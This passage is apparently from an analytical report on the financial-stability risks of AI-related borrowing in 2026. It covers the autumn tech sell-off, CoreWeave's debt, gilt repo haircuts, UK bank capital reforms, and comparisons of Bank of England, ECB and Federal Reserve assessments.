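
The ETFs were also only one cause of the turbulence. The South Korean market had six emergency trading halts in the first half of 2026, as many as in its previous history, and the new funds existed for only the last five weeks of that period. The central bank also blamed the market's dependence on chipmakers and portfolio changes by foreign investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Bank of Korea flags chipmaker-linked derivatives*. The bank found that overseas hedge funds had built up large leveraged positions in the chipmakers and then sold them during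 a steep fall in July.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Technology shares peaked on 6 October. By the end of the month chip shares had lost 15.6%, while the S&P 500 was down less than 1%. Hedge funds sold about $20 billion of technology shares in two weeks. Hedgeweek reports that they sold $3.50 of existing holdings for every $1 they added in new bets against the sector, so most of them were probably trying to reduce risk.

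The American midterm elections on 3 November also made investors worry that political opposition would slow data-centre construction. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, according to The Next Web. That week, Goldman's long-short clients reduced their total positions from about 216% of their own money to 207.5%. This was the largest weekly drop since March 2020, according to EconoTimes, but it was only about 4%, and the data cover one bank's clients.

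The index recovered to about 25,100 by 13 November and then lost 10% in a week, its biggest weekly fall since March 2020. More than half of that fall came on Friday 20 November, when the index dropped 5.3% to 22,618 and the S&P 500 dropped 3.7% to 6,910, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Nvidia, which had just announced that its quarterly revenue had doubled, lost 14% that day after reports that the American securities regulator was examining its accounting.

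| Week to 20 November 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23% |
| Taiwan's main share index | 17.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 10% |
| S&P 500 | 8.6% |
| Kospi (South Korea) | 8% |
| Hedge funds worldwide, on average | More than 3% |

Most of these figures come from Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025 amid AI selloff*. Hedge funds lost much less than the market, partly because they had been selling for weeks.

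Other funds sold because their rules required it. Trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, sold about $57 billion of shares in a month, according to Goldman estimates in Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff*.

The FPC concluded that some hedge funds had amplified the fall after the elections, but it did not estimate by how much. The amount cannot be calculated from the trading data, because they do not show whether a fund sold to meet a margin call or because it had changed its view of AI. Both kinds of sale push the price down, but only a fund that sold to meet a margin call is likely to have to sell again because the price fell.

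### Weaker borrowers and CoreWeave's bonds

The Bank of England record reports a sharp rise in spreads on CCC-rated debt and weaker AI borrowers but gives no figures. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing and had $35.6 billion of debt in June, give some idea of the scale. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). At those rates, annual interest on a new $1 billion bond would rise from about $97 million to about $150 million.

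*CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, reported that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 and 2032 traded as low as the mid-70s in cents per dollar of face value on 15 October. An investor who had paid close to full price in June had a paper loss of about a quarter. Insuring $10 million of the debt against default cost $1.1 million to $1.2 million a year. If lenders expected to recover 40% after a default, that price would match a default risk of roughly 19% a year. The risk they expected was probably lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking the risk.

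Investors' opinion had changed quickly. In June they had accepted 7% on $1.59 billion of high-yield bonds for a data centre that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). The developer Applied Digital issued these bonds, so the yield is not directly comparable with CoreWeave's own.

The price of CoreWeave's debt fell again on 22 October, although analysts thought companies like it had other ways to raise money, according to Burns (2026) in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*. After the midterms, CoreWeave's 2032 bond again yielded more than 16%, and insuring its debt cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to Owen (2026) in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*, a summary of a CNBC report.

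The wider high-yield market was under much less strain. High-yield bonds yielded 8.41% on average in mid-October, the highest in 18 months but little more than half CoreWeave's rate (EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026)). CoreWeave still pays the original rate on bonds it has already sold, so the higher yield raises its interest costs only when it borrows again.

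Losses could spread through the funds that own this debt. If savers take money out of a high-yield bond fund, its manager may not want to sell CoreWeave's bonds at 75 cents on the dollar and may sell a healthy retailer's bonds instead. The retailer would then have to pay more interest on its next bond. The FPC fears that a further tightening of credit conditions would raise British businesses' borrowing costs in this way.

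### Private credit

Losses in private credit take longer to appear because the loans have no market price. A fund might value a data-centre loan at 95 cents on the dollar when a buyer would pay only 75. Investors who suspect this have a reason to withdraw first, because anyone who gets out at the higher value passes the loss on to those who stay.

Funds can limit withdrawals to protect the remaining investors and avoid selling loans in a hurry. But an investor who asked for $10 million and received $5 million may have to sell $5 million of shares or bonds to raise the rest. A private credit fund that has borrowed from a bank may also need to raise cash if the bank marks down the loans it holds as security and asks for some of its money back.

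In November the Bank of England found signs of rising stress in parts of private credit. It judged that the sector's weaknesses had not changed much overall and that British borrowers were less affected. That is mildly reassuring, but problems with recent data-centre loans may not have shown up yet, since many of the buildings have not opened.

### Banks, insurers and pension funds

A prime broker loses money only after a fund has lost everything it put in. In the first example, the bank lent $75 million against $100 million of shares. If those shares had all been Nvidia's, the 23% fall in one week would have cut their value to $77 million, and a bank that waited until the end of the week for its money would have had a margin of only $2 million. Banks therefore make margin calls daily and try to sell early, which protects them but makes prices fall more steeply for everyone else.

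Insurers are better able to wait, because most of their payments to customers fall due over decades. But an insurer may have to sell if many customers cash in their policies at once, or if a downgrade requires it to hold more capital against a bond.

A fall in AI shares directly reduces the savings of people whose pensions depend on investment returns. Pension schemes that promise a fixed pension often hold fewer shares, but some have borrowed against gilts and must provide cash when gilt prices fall. In September 2022 many British schemes had to sell gilts to raise this cash, which drove prices down further until the Bank of England stepped in to buy. A scheme with much of its money in private credit would find it harder to raise cash quickly, so it would be more likely to sell gilts.

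### Resilience or a small shock?

The FPC reported limited spillovers from the autumn's market falls. It reached that view on 19 November, the day before the Nasdaq fell 5.3%, but the Report repeated the finding a week later, when prices had partly recovered.

In the autumn, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 19.8% from its October peak, and Nvidia lost nearly half its value. No major bank or hedge fund is known to have failed as a result. Investors also distinguished between companies, which they would not have done in a general rush for cash. On 20 November, technology shares in the S&P 500 fell 7.1%, while makers of everyday goods gained 0.7% (Xinhua).

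The lending behind AI was tested much less severely. No hyperscaler missed a payment, AI revenue kept growing, and Nvidia did not have to pay out on its guarantees. Spreads on higher-rated companies' debt moved little. Investors were worried about losses that had not yet happened, so the autumn shows little about what lenders would do if a large tenant stopped paying rent.

It also helped that funds could reduce their borrowing over several weeks. By late November hedge funds had cut their leverage to a five-year low, according to Goldman data reported by Hedgeweek. They would therefore have less to sell if markets fell again. But JPMorgan analysts thought the selling could continue, because funds still held more than they usually do at the end of a severe rout.

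The autumn is therefore good evidence that markets can absorb a large fall in AI shares when borrowers keep paying. The FPC's warning is mainly about a sharper fall combined with defaults, which would put pressure on funds, banks and bond investors at the same time.

### When government bonds fall too

Investors often buy government bonds when shares crash, which offsets some of the losses for anyone who owns both. This happened on 20 November, when the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by as much as 0.14 percentage points, which would have raised their price by about 1%.

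Government bonds would not protect investors from a crash in AI shares caused by rising interest rates. Higher rates reduce both the price of existing bonds and what investors will pay for AI profits that are years away, so a fund that owns bonds and AI shares would lose money on both. The conditions for this existed in autumn 2026, when American bond yields reached their highest since 2002 and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December.

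Doubts about a government's finances could have a similar effect. French bonds fell in the autumn partly because of such doubts, and market participants told the FPC that hedge funds had added to the fall by reducing their positions. Hedge funds use similar strategies in several countries, so a fund that loses money on French bonds may sell gilts or AI shares to raise cash. A fund that loses money on AI shares may sell French bonds or gilts, because it can usually find a buyer within minutes. The spillover into gilts was small in both cases this time.

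Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, thought in October that the first shock was more likely to come from bonds. HedgeCo.Net's *Bank of England’s Breeden Warned Hedge Funds’ Growing Bond-Market Role Raises Spillover* (2026) quotes her describing the hedge funds that increasingly hold government debt as "price-sensitive, leveraged, international". It also cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that hedge funds' gross assets grew from about $4 trillion in 2013 to $13 trillion in early 2026.

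### Zero haircuts in gilt repo

Hedge funds borrow against gilts through repo, short for repurchase agreement. The fund sells a gilt to a lender and agrees to buy it back later, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, and the difference is the interest. Funds use repo for strategies such as the basis trade. In this trade, they buy a government bond and sell a futures contract on it to profit from a gap between the two prices. The gap is so small that the trade is worthwhile only with a lot of borrowed money.

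Lenders can limit this borrowing with a haircut, the amount by which the loan falls short of the gilt's value. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow £98 against a £100 gilt and must supply the other £2, so its leverage on the trade cannot exceed 50. With no haircut, it can borrow the full £100. The FPC notes that haircuts are low and often zero in gilt repo that does not go through a clearing house, an institution that stands between borrower and lender and collects security from both. A lender may accept a zero haircut because it holds other security from the same fund, or because the fund's trades offset each other.

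Suppose a fund holds £10 billion of gilts with no haircut and keeps £200 million in cash for emergencies. It then loses £100 million of that cash on AI shares, and its lenders become nervous and ask for a 2% haircut. The remaining £100 million covers that haircut on only £5 billion of gilts, so the fund has to sell the other £5 billion, even though gilt prices have not moved. Without the loss on AI shares, it could have met the new haircut in full and sold nothing.

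Hedge funds' borrowing against gilts reached about £100 billion in November 2025, the most since the Bank began tracking it in 2017, according to City AM's *Bank of England sounds alarm on leveraged hedge fund bond bets*. By November 2026 their net repo borrowing had fallen somewhat since July, but the FPC still considered their leverage high by historical standards. Goldman's five-year low is consistent with this because it covers one bank's clients and mainly reflects their trading in shares.

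In September 2025 the Bank suggested greater use of clearing houses and higher margin requirements, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Sees Rising Financial Risks From AI and Lending* (2025). Minimum haircuts would make borrowing more expensive in normal times and could discourage some funds from buying gilts that the government needs to sell. But funds would already have some of their own money in each trade when a panic began, so lenders would have less reason to demand more.

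The FPC acknowledges that its looser leverage rules for banks might let funds borrow more, and it is relying on the repo reforms to contain that risk. The Bank plans to publish a timetable for the reforms in the first half of 2027. Until they take effect, a lender in an overnight repo can raise the haircut from zero the next morning.

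## How much UK banks could absorb, and why their capital requirements are being cut

When a hedge fund or a data-centre owner cannot repay a bank, the bank takes the loss out of its capital. A bank with plenty of capital can keep lending, but one that is short of it may refuse loans even to customers who could repay them, which would hurt people who never owned AI shares.

### How capital absorbs a loss

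A bank funds its loans with both borrowing, including deposits, which it has to repay, and capital, which it does not. The shareholders' part of that capital is called common equity Tier 1 (CET1). Tier 1 capital also includes certain bonds that can be written off or turned into shares if the bank gets into difficulty.

Regulators set the main requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets at less than their full value. Suppose a British bank has £600 million of mortgages, £350 million of business loans and £50 million of gilts, with risk weights of 25%, 100% and zero. Its risk-weighted assets are £150 million plus £350 million, or £500 million. If its Tier 1 capital requirement is 13%, it needs £65 million of that capital, and depositors and other lenders can supply the remaining £935 million of its funding.

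If the bank then loses £10 million on business loans, its capital falls to £55 million and its risk-weighted assets to £490 million, a ratio of 11.2%. To get back to 13% without raising new capital, it would have to shed about £67 million of business loans, a fifth of those it has left. If the FPC cut the countercyclical capital buffer from 2% to zero, the bank would need only 11% and would not have to shed any loans.

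According to the Bank of England, the FPC found no evidence in November that banks were restricting lending to protect their capital, and it left the buffer unchanged. Raising the buffer rate would have had little effect on AI borrowing, because most of it is outside the UK, where the buffer doesn't apply.

### The 2025 stress test

The Bank of England tests the largest lenders by estimating how a hypothetical crisis would affect their capital. The 2025 test covered Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander UK and Standard Chartered. In the scenario, a global supply shock pushed UK inflation to 10% and the Bank's interest rate to 8%. The UK economy shrank by 5%, unemployment reached 8.5% and house prices fell by 28%.

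White and Seers (2025) reported in *Bank of England eases bank capital requirements in bid to boost growth* that all seven banks passed. Their combined CET1 ratio fell from about 14.5% to a low of about 11%. The Bank of England concluded that they could keep supporting the economy even if conditions were materially worse than expected.

The scenario included steep falls in asset prices, but AI did not trigger them. The Bank set the scenario in March 2025, before most of the borrowing described in its later warnings. The test did not cover a large AI developer stopping its rent payments, or private credit funds losing heavily on data centres. It matched the other troubles of 2026 better, since it combined a supply shock with rising interest rates.

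The banks also began the test with more capital than required. The FPC's system-wide benchmark is Tier 1 capital of around 13%, which the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* equates to a CET1 ratio of around 11%. If the banks had started at 11% and lost as much, they would have finished at about 7.5%. The comfortable result was therefore due in good part to capital that banks held by choice, and the FPC now wants them to feel able to hold less of it.

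### What UK banks have at stake in AI

It is clearer how UK banks could lose money on AI than how much they could lose. The Committee's Record gives no figure for UK banks' exposure to AI companies, and the Federal Reserve's estimate of close to $1 trillion covers only American banking groups.

A bank is directly exposed if it lends to a data-centre developer, or if it agrees to arrange a loan and cannot sell it to investors before prices fall. It is indirectly exposed if it lends to a private credit fund that has financed data centres, or to a hedge fund that owns AI shares. Andrew Bailey told MPs in July that growth in hedge fund borrowing mattered to banks because banks are the "ultimate provider of liquidity", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

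The major UK banks returned £9.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026). A £20 billion loss on AI lending would equal a little over two quarters of payments at that rate. If the banks' risk-weighted assets are roughly £1.8 trillion, that loss would lower their combined capital ratio by about 1.1 percentage points, less than a third of the fall in the stress test.

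The loss would be more dangerous if one bank took most of it. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. Archegos had used swaps to bet on a handful of shares. Other banks had lent to it too, and none of them could see its total borrowing.

A recession would probably cost British banks more than their AI loans would. If a crash in AI shares led companies to cut jobs, banks would lose money on mortgages, credit cards and lending to small businesses. The 2025 test covers that risk well, whatever starts the recession.

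### What the FPC proposes to cut

The November proposals concern the capital that banks must hold against UK lending. The requirements include the countercyclical buffer, a separate buffer of 1% to 2% for lenders whose failure would do the most damage in the UK, and minimums known as Pillar 2A. The PRA sets these minimums for each bank to cover risks that the standard calculation misses, such as lending too much in one country.

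In 2019 the FPC raised the normal rate of the countercyclical buffer from 1% to 2%. To compensate, regulators lowered Pillar 2A, but by only half as much. The PRA will now propose offsetting the whole increase. It will also propose updating its 2015 method for measuring geographic concentration, which should reduce requirements for banks that lend mostly in Britain.

| Average Tier 1 requirement, as a share of risk-weighted assets | Now | Proposed | Reduction |
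|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks focused on UK lending | 13.6% | 13.0% | 0.6 points |
| All major UK banks | 13.1% | 12.8% | 0.3 points |

These averages leave out both the extra capital that supervisors demand from particular banks and the buffers that foreign authorities set on overseas loans. With those included, the major banks' requirement would be 13.2%.

In July the FPC had already proposed changes to the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and applies alongside the main requirement. Business Quarter reports that the minimum would fall from 3.25% to 3%, and that the FPC would add a 0.25% buffer it could release in a crisis. Stephen Blyth, an external member of the FPC, told the Treasury Committee that the reforms also corrected an oddity from 2019. He said the leverage buffer had risen with the countercyclical buffer without a matching reduction elsewhere, which had affected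 domestic lenders most.

Together, the two sets of changes amount to about 50 basis points of risk-weighted assets in normal times. None of them took effect in November. The authorities plan to consult on the leverage rules in early 2027 and on Pillar 2A in the first half of that year.

In December 2025, the FPC had also lowered its benchmark for how much capital the banking system needs from around 14% to around 13%. Regulators still have to change the rules that apply to each bank. The November proposals bring those rules into line with the benchmark, so adding its one-percentage-point cut to the 50 basis points would count much of the same reduction twice.

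### £100 billion or £175 billion of lending

Press accounts gave two figures for the extra lending that the reforms would allow. A Reuters report in *Al Bayan* (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, put the extra lending from the changes to Pillar 2A at about £100 billion. Now Finance's *【英倫銀行】擬降資本要求 額外釋放1750億英鎊* (2026), from Hong Kong, gave £175 billion for the full reduction of 50 basis points, including the leverage changes. The figures are consistent, because Pillar 2A accounts for 30 of the 50 basis points, and three-fifths of £175 billion is £105 billion.

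Both figures are amounts banks could lend, but no bank has promised to lend them. Banks can also use the freed capital for dividends and share buybacks, according to Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026).

Half a percent of £1.8 trillion is £9 billion of capital, which would support £175 billion of new loans if their average risk weight were about 40%. The major banks paid almost exactly £9 billion to shareholders in the third quarter alone. They could have kept that money and lent another £175 billion, so a shortage of capital probably isn't holding back lending in Britain.

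### Lower requirements beside a louder warning

In December 2025 the FPC also warned of rising global risks on the day it lowered its capital benchmark, a change Bailey called a "sensible reflection of conditions", according to City AM's *Bank of England warns of rising global threat*.

The Committee argues that the two decisions deal with different questions. The benchmark is meant to suit both good years and bad, while the countercyclical buffer, which the FPC did not reduce, is used to respond to changing risks. The November changes also help domestic lenders most. Those banks lost less capital on average in the 2025 stress test than banks with more business abroad, and the 2022/23 test showed a similar pattern. They are also less likely to lend large sums to hedge funds that trade American technology shares.

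This answers part of the objection, but it is weaker on the danger the FPC stressed in November, that several things could go wrong at once. Higher interest rates are already leaving some British households with less money to spare, and that would affect domestic lenders first. The FPC accepts that one stress test cannot settle the matter, because banks have to withstand a range of crises.

The leverage reforms are harder to reconcile with the warning. Lending to a hedge fund against gilts carries little or no risk weight, so the leverage ratio is often the binding limit. In July, only "most" FPC members judged that the benefits of the reforms outweighed the costs. Blyth said that everyone wanted to correct the 2019 oddity, but that the package also slightly lowered requirements for some other institutions, which could allow more borrowing in markets. Randall Kroszner, another external member,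 thought a 20-basis-point change in the leverage ratio was too small to matter. He, Bailey and Blyth all saw haircuts and other market rules as better tools, but the gilt repo reforms do not yet have a timetable.

### Objections from both sides

Blyth told MPs that when the Bank asked for views, academics and bank analysts had argued for higher capital requirements. Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat MP, said banks had made the same case for lighter rules before 2008 "and in the process they blew up the global economy". Bailey replied that this history influenced him a good deal. He thought the system had become resilient again, but rejected the idea that regulators could therefore relax.

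Banks argue that the cuts are too small. John Glen, a former Treasury minister, told the hearing that large UK banks faced an effective requirement nearer 14.25% than 13%, and that some banks put their disadvantage against American rivals at 1.9 percentage points. Bailey said the gap between 13% and the effective requirement would narrow with Basel 3.1, a revision of the international rules for measuring risk, and that some banks had higher requirements because they managed risk badly. Kroszner doubted that anyone could measure the disadvantage against American rivals precisely, because American banks count their assets under different accounting rules.

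Reuters reports that the Chancellor, John Healey, also urged officials to be bolder in the weeks before the Report, and that the lobby group UK Finance proposed reforms worth about £250 billion. Reuters describes the £250 billion as bank capital, but it must be lending capacity, because UK Finance had earlier put the sector's extra capital at no more than £54 billion, according to City AM.

The FPC refused to go much further. It places its 13% benchmark towards the lower end of the range likely to be best for growth, which leaves little room for more cuts. With less capital, banks could lose the confidence of markets sooner after a loss and have to pay more to borrow. Depositors and taxpayers would also have less protection if a bank failed. If Britain undercut international standards, it would find it harder to persuade other countries to keep to them, and it depends on those standards to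 limit shocks from abroad.

Bailey's main reply to the banks was that there is no fixed "lump of capital" for regulators to spread further, because banks earn more than their investors require and can choose to put those profits into new lending. This is a strong argument against large cuts to capital requirements. It also weakens the claim that the smaller cuts will do much for growth, because a bank that prefers to pay out its profits may pay out the freed capital too. The better argument for the November changes is that they remove an overlap that made domestic lending more expensive than its risks justified.

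### What the FPC did about AI financing

None of the capital changes treats AI loans differently from other loans. The FPC has no Recommendation or Direction on AI financing in force, so it is relying on banks and their supervisors to control individual risks.

Supervisors can require more capital from a bank that concentrates its lending in one activity or cannot show that it manages risk properly, and Bailey confirmed to MPs that they do. They could use this power on a bank that had lent to six private credit funds without knowing that all six depended on the same tenant. The FPC can also direct the PRA to raise capital requirements on banks' lending to other financial firms, which could cover loans to such funds, but it has not done so for AI.

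The Bank is also trying to learn more about private markets. In December 2025 it began an exercise in which it asks banks and investment funds how they would act in a severe downturn, to find out whether their combined responses would make the downturn worse.

The FPC could use the next bank stress test, due to start in the first quarter of 2027, to examine AI directly. It could combine a crash in AI shares with defaults on data-centre loans and ask each bank to trace its losses through the funds it finances. The Committee will also decide before the test begins whether lower capital requirements should mean a lower pass mark.

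## How other authorities assess the same financing

The US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank (ECB) both examined AI financing in the two weeks before the Bank of England's warning. Like the Bank, they found that AI share prices depend on very high future profits, that debt is growing fast and that outsiders struggle to see who would bear a loss. The three central banks differ more over how exposed their own banks are.

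### The European Central Bank's $4 trillion

The ECB's review of 18 November has a section on how AI companies' need for outside money is linking different markets. The FPC reached a similar conclusion the next day. *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the ECB's estimate that eight companies had off-balance-sheet commitments of more than $4 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. That was well above the liabilities on their balance sheets.

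The Bank of England's total is also about $4 trillion, but it includes debt that the companies already record. All three central banks counted Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and each added other companies.

| | Bank of England | ECB | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Just over $4tn | More than $4tn | More than $3tn |
| Recorded debt | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other companies | SpaceX | Nvidia, Broadcom, Anthropic | Nvidia, Broadcom |

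Anthropic's commitments probably account for most of the gap between the ECB's and the Fed's figures. Adding the $895.4 billion it had committed at the end of September would take the Fed's figure to about $3.9 trillion. But including Anthropic also increases the double counting. It has promised at least $231 billion to Google and Amazon for computing, and the total already includes the chip orders and building leases they need to supply it.

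Puga and five ECB colleagues (2026) set out the reasons for concern in *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, a box in the review. They describe hyperscalers' promises to pay for other companies' data centres as "debt-like in economic terms", even though the promises do not yet appear as debt. They also warn that some loans will outlast the equipment they paid for, and that leverage is building up outside the banks.

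The ECB also argues that circular deals inflate the revenue that both sides can expect. Profits can be circular too, because Alphabet and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, which is also their customer, and report a gain when its valuation rises.

The ECB's downside case begins with disappointing earnings. Suppose a company earns $150 billion a year and has $150 billion of debt. Over the next few years, new data centres open and add $200 billion of lease liabilities to its balance sheet. If its earnings have grown to $250 billion by then, it owes 1.4 times what it earns in a year. If they are still $150 billion, it owes 2.3 times as much, and rating agencies may downgrade it.

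Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when the American bank Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet vehicles onto its own books. The comparison is useful for understanding the accounting but less useful for judging how quickly the danger could develop. Citigroup's vehicles had paid for long-term assets with short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing. Data-centre leases reach the balance sheet one building at a time, which gives a company years to raise money or cut its spending.

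The ECB does not expect an AI correction to cause large direct losses at euro area banks. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, wrote in the ECB review that banks could still suffer through their "strong links with non-banks", such as investment funds and insurers. The ECB had found in May that euro area banks were much less exposed to private credit than they had once been to American subprime mortgages. It added that the exposure could grow if private credit became a major source of money for data centres, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

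Vujčić also supports keeping banks' capital buffers and limits on household borrowing in place, with room to adjust them later, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). The Bank of England also left its countercyclical buffer unchanged, but backed lower capital requirements elsewhere.

### American companies in the euro bond market

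European investors have long owned American technology shares, and they now also lend to those companies in euros. Big technology companies had sold about €40 billion of bonds in European markets by the start of September 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Le Big tech affollano i mercati Ue* (2026). By then, Amazon and Alphabet were the year's biggest corporate borrowers in the euro bond market, the broadcaster Arise TV reported.

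*Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (Vaz Cruz, 2026) is a separate box on this market in the ECB's review. An ECB blog post in August, which Vaz Cruz also worked on, used Bloomberg data on outstanding bonds to compare the maturities of the hyperscalers' debt and other technology companies' debt, and the credit ratings of American and euro area borrowers. The post warned that investors have limited room for more debt of this kind, and that if the hyperscalers kept borrowing, other companies and even governments might have to pay more to borrow.

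Lagarde (2026), the ECB's president, told two members of the European Parliament in a letter on 6 November that there was little sign of this so far. The hyperscalers' heavy borrowing had raised their own costs in dollars and euros. It had only slightly and temporarily affected when similar companies sold bonds and what they paid, and had not significantly affected government bond yields. Investors had bought the new bonds without difficulty while adding to their holdings of government debt. Lagarde thought the newcomers might even help other borrowers by attracting more investors to the euro market.

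This sounds less worrying than the FPC's view that AI investment may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. Both can be true, because Lagarde was writing about the hyperscalers' euro bonds and the FPC about AI's total demand for savings. Lagarde also accepted that AI investment and government borrowing were competing for funds. She expected AI-related bond sales to grow substantially and to come from a wider range of companies, with uncertain effects on yields.

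### The Federal Reserve's new chapter on data centres

The Fed's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November contains a section on borrowing for data centres, which none of the previous five editions had. Lichtenberg reports that AI-related debt issuance had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed, which calls this category "advanced computing", estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of such debt was outstanding in public markets and said that private loans made the total harder to measure.

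The Fed attributes about 31% of the investment-grade bonds sold by non-financial companies in 2026 to advanced computing, up from less than 6% in 2023. That is almost four times the Bank of England's 8% share for the hyperscalers. The Fed includes many more borrowers than the hyperscalers and leaves out banks, which are among the largest sellers of bonds. Its figure is the better guide to how hard it has become for investors in non-financial companies' bonds to avoid AI.

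The Fed also said that buyers of the riskier debt include high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies, which are American funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, some of these funds were already limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving them than coming in. They may therefore have less to lend just as data-centre developers need to refinance.

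Yicai reports that chip designers often guarantee the resale value of chips that a borrower has pledged as security. The Fed concluded that chip designers and hyperscalers could lose far more in a downturn than their balance-sheet liabilities indicate. It also thought that investment in data centres could soon outpace the telecom boom of the late 1990s.

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who discussed the $3 trillion in a speech on 16 November, said that off-balance-sheet commitments had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He expected opacity to make a sell-off worse, because investors who can't tell which companies are in trouble may sell their holdings in all of them.

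### What the Fed's market contacts fear

Twice a year, the Fed asks people at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms what could threaten financial stability. In autumn 2025, 30% of them named AI, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The share rose to 50% in spring 2026 and 87% that autumn.

The samples are small, so the exact percentages mean little. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* says that the spring survey covered 20 people, so the 50% who named AI were ten people. In the autumn, 20 of 23 people named it, a rise too large to dismiss.

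The people who named AI also had different worries. Some feared cyber attacks that use AI, while others feared complex financing or a fall in share prices if AI profits grew more slowly, according to 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. The survey therefore does not show that 87% of market professionals fear a debt crisis.

| Risk named in autumn 2026 | Share of contacts |
|---|---|
| AI | 87% |
| Broad fall in the price of risky assets | 52% |
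| Higher long-term interest rates | 48% |
| Cyber attacks | 43% |
| Sustainability of government debt | 43% |

Respondents could name several risks, some of which overlap. Yicai reports that they thought cyber attacks and problems with government debt would have the most severe consequences. The Fed collected the answers in September and October, before AI shares fell following the midterm elections.

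### Shares, debt and the size of a loss

A crash in AI shares would probably destroy much more wealth than defaults on AI debt. If the $1.1 trillion of public debt in the Fed's estimate lost a quarter of its value, as CoreWeave's bonds did, investors would lose $275 billion. In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in market value.

Debt can do more damage for each dollar lost, because lenders owe money to others. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports the ECB's concern that debt-funded investment could spread losses from shares to other markets. The FPC goes a little further and treats the structure of the debt as a danger in itself.

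In *Financing the AI boom* (January 2026), Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) saw the clearest signs of excess in shares. They noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets were pricing in. Some gap is normal, since only shareholders gain if AI does very well, but a large one also means that shares have further to fall if the lenders' more cautious view proves right.

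The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that people who focus on share prices may miss slower changes. It warns that the AI building boom could alter the structure of the financial system for years, even without a sudden crash.

Banks' possible losses are harder to estimate, because the largest American banking groups' exposure of close to $1 trillion includes both safe and risky borrowers. If a tenth of the $1 trillion went into default and the banks recovered 60% of that amount, they would lose $40 billion. If a third went into default and they recovered 40%, they would lose $200 billion. The total alone does not show which scenario is more likely.

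The Fed has begun work that could narrow the range. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said on 16 November that staff were modelling several AI scenarios, including an economic boom and a disappointment.

### The case that the danger is overstated

Aldasoro and two colleagues at the BIS wrote that the risks to the economy and the financial system "appear moderate". They were judging how much harm a fall in the AI boom would do to everyone other than investors. They still thought investors were at risk, because the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. Several findings in the later Fed and ECB reports support their judgement about the wider risks.

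One objection to the alarm is that the Fed's $3 trillion of commitments is mostly future business costs, which some of the world's most profitable companies will pay over many years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the accounts of the seven companies and found that most of it consisted of their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies, which could suddenly fall due if one of those companies failed, made up only about 4%, or roughly $120 billion. That figure is plausible because Nvidia's guarantees alone had a maximum of $118 billion in October.

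The small share of guarantees offers limited reassurance, because if 96% of the total is in leases and orders rather than guarantees, the companies are more likely to have to pay most of it. The argument therefore depends on their ability to pay, which is very strong at Microsoft and Alphabet but less certain at Oracle, which borrows heavily.

The Fed said that circular financing could also limit the wider effects of a downturn by allowing large companies to absorb losses. In the Ohio deal, for example, much of the loss from an OpenAI bankruptcy would fall on Nvidia's shareholders, who, unlike a bank's depositors, could not demand their money back. The protection is weaker for developers without a rich backer, many of which borrow from the high-yield funds and private lenders that the Fed identified as holding the riskier debt.

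The condition of the banks is perhaps the best reason to doubt comparisons with 2008, when banks had so little capital that mortgage losses left some insolvent. In autumn 2026, American banks reported capital close to record levels, and the ECB considered euro area banks well placed to absorb shocks. Household debt in the United States was falling relative to the size of the economy, and most homeowners there owed much less than their homes were worth. A bank that lost money on a data centre would therefore be less likely to face many mortgage defaults at the same time, though a deep recession could change that.

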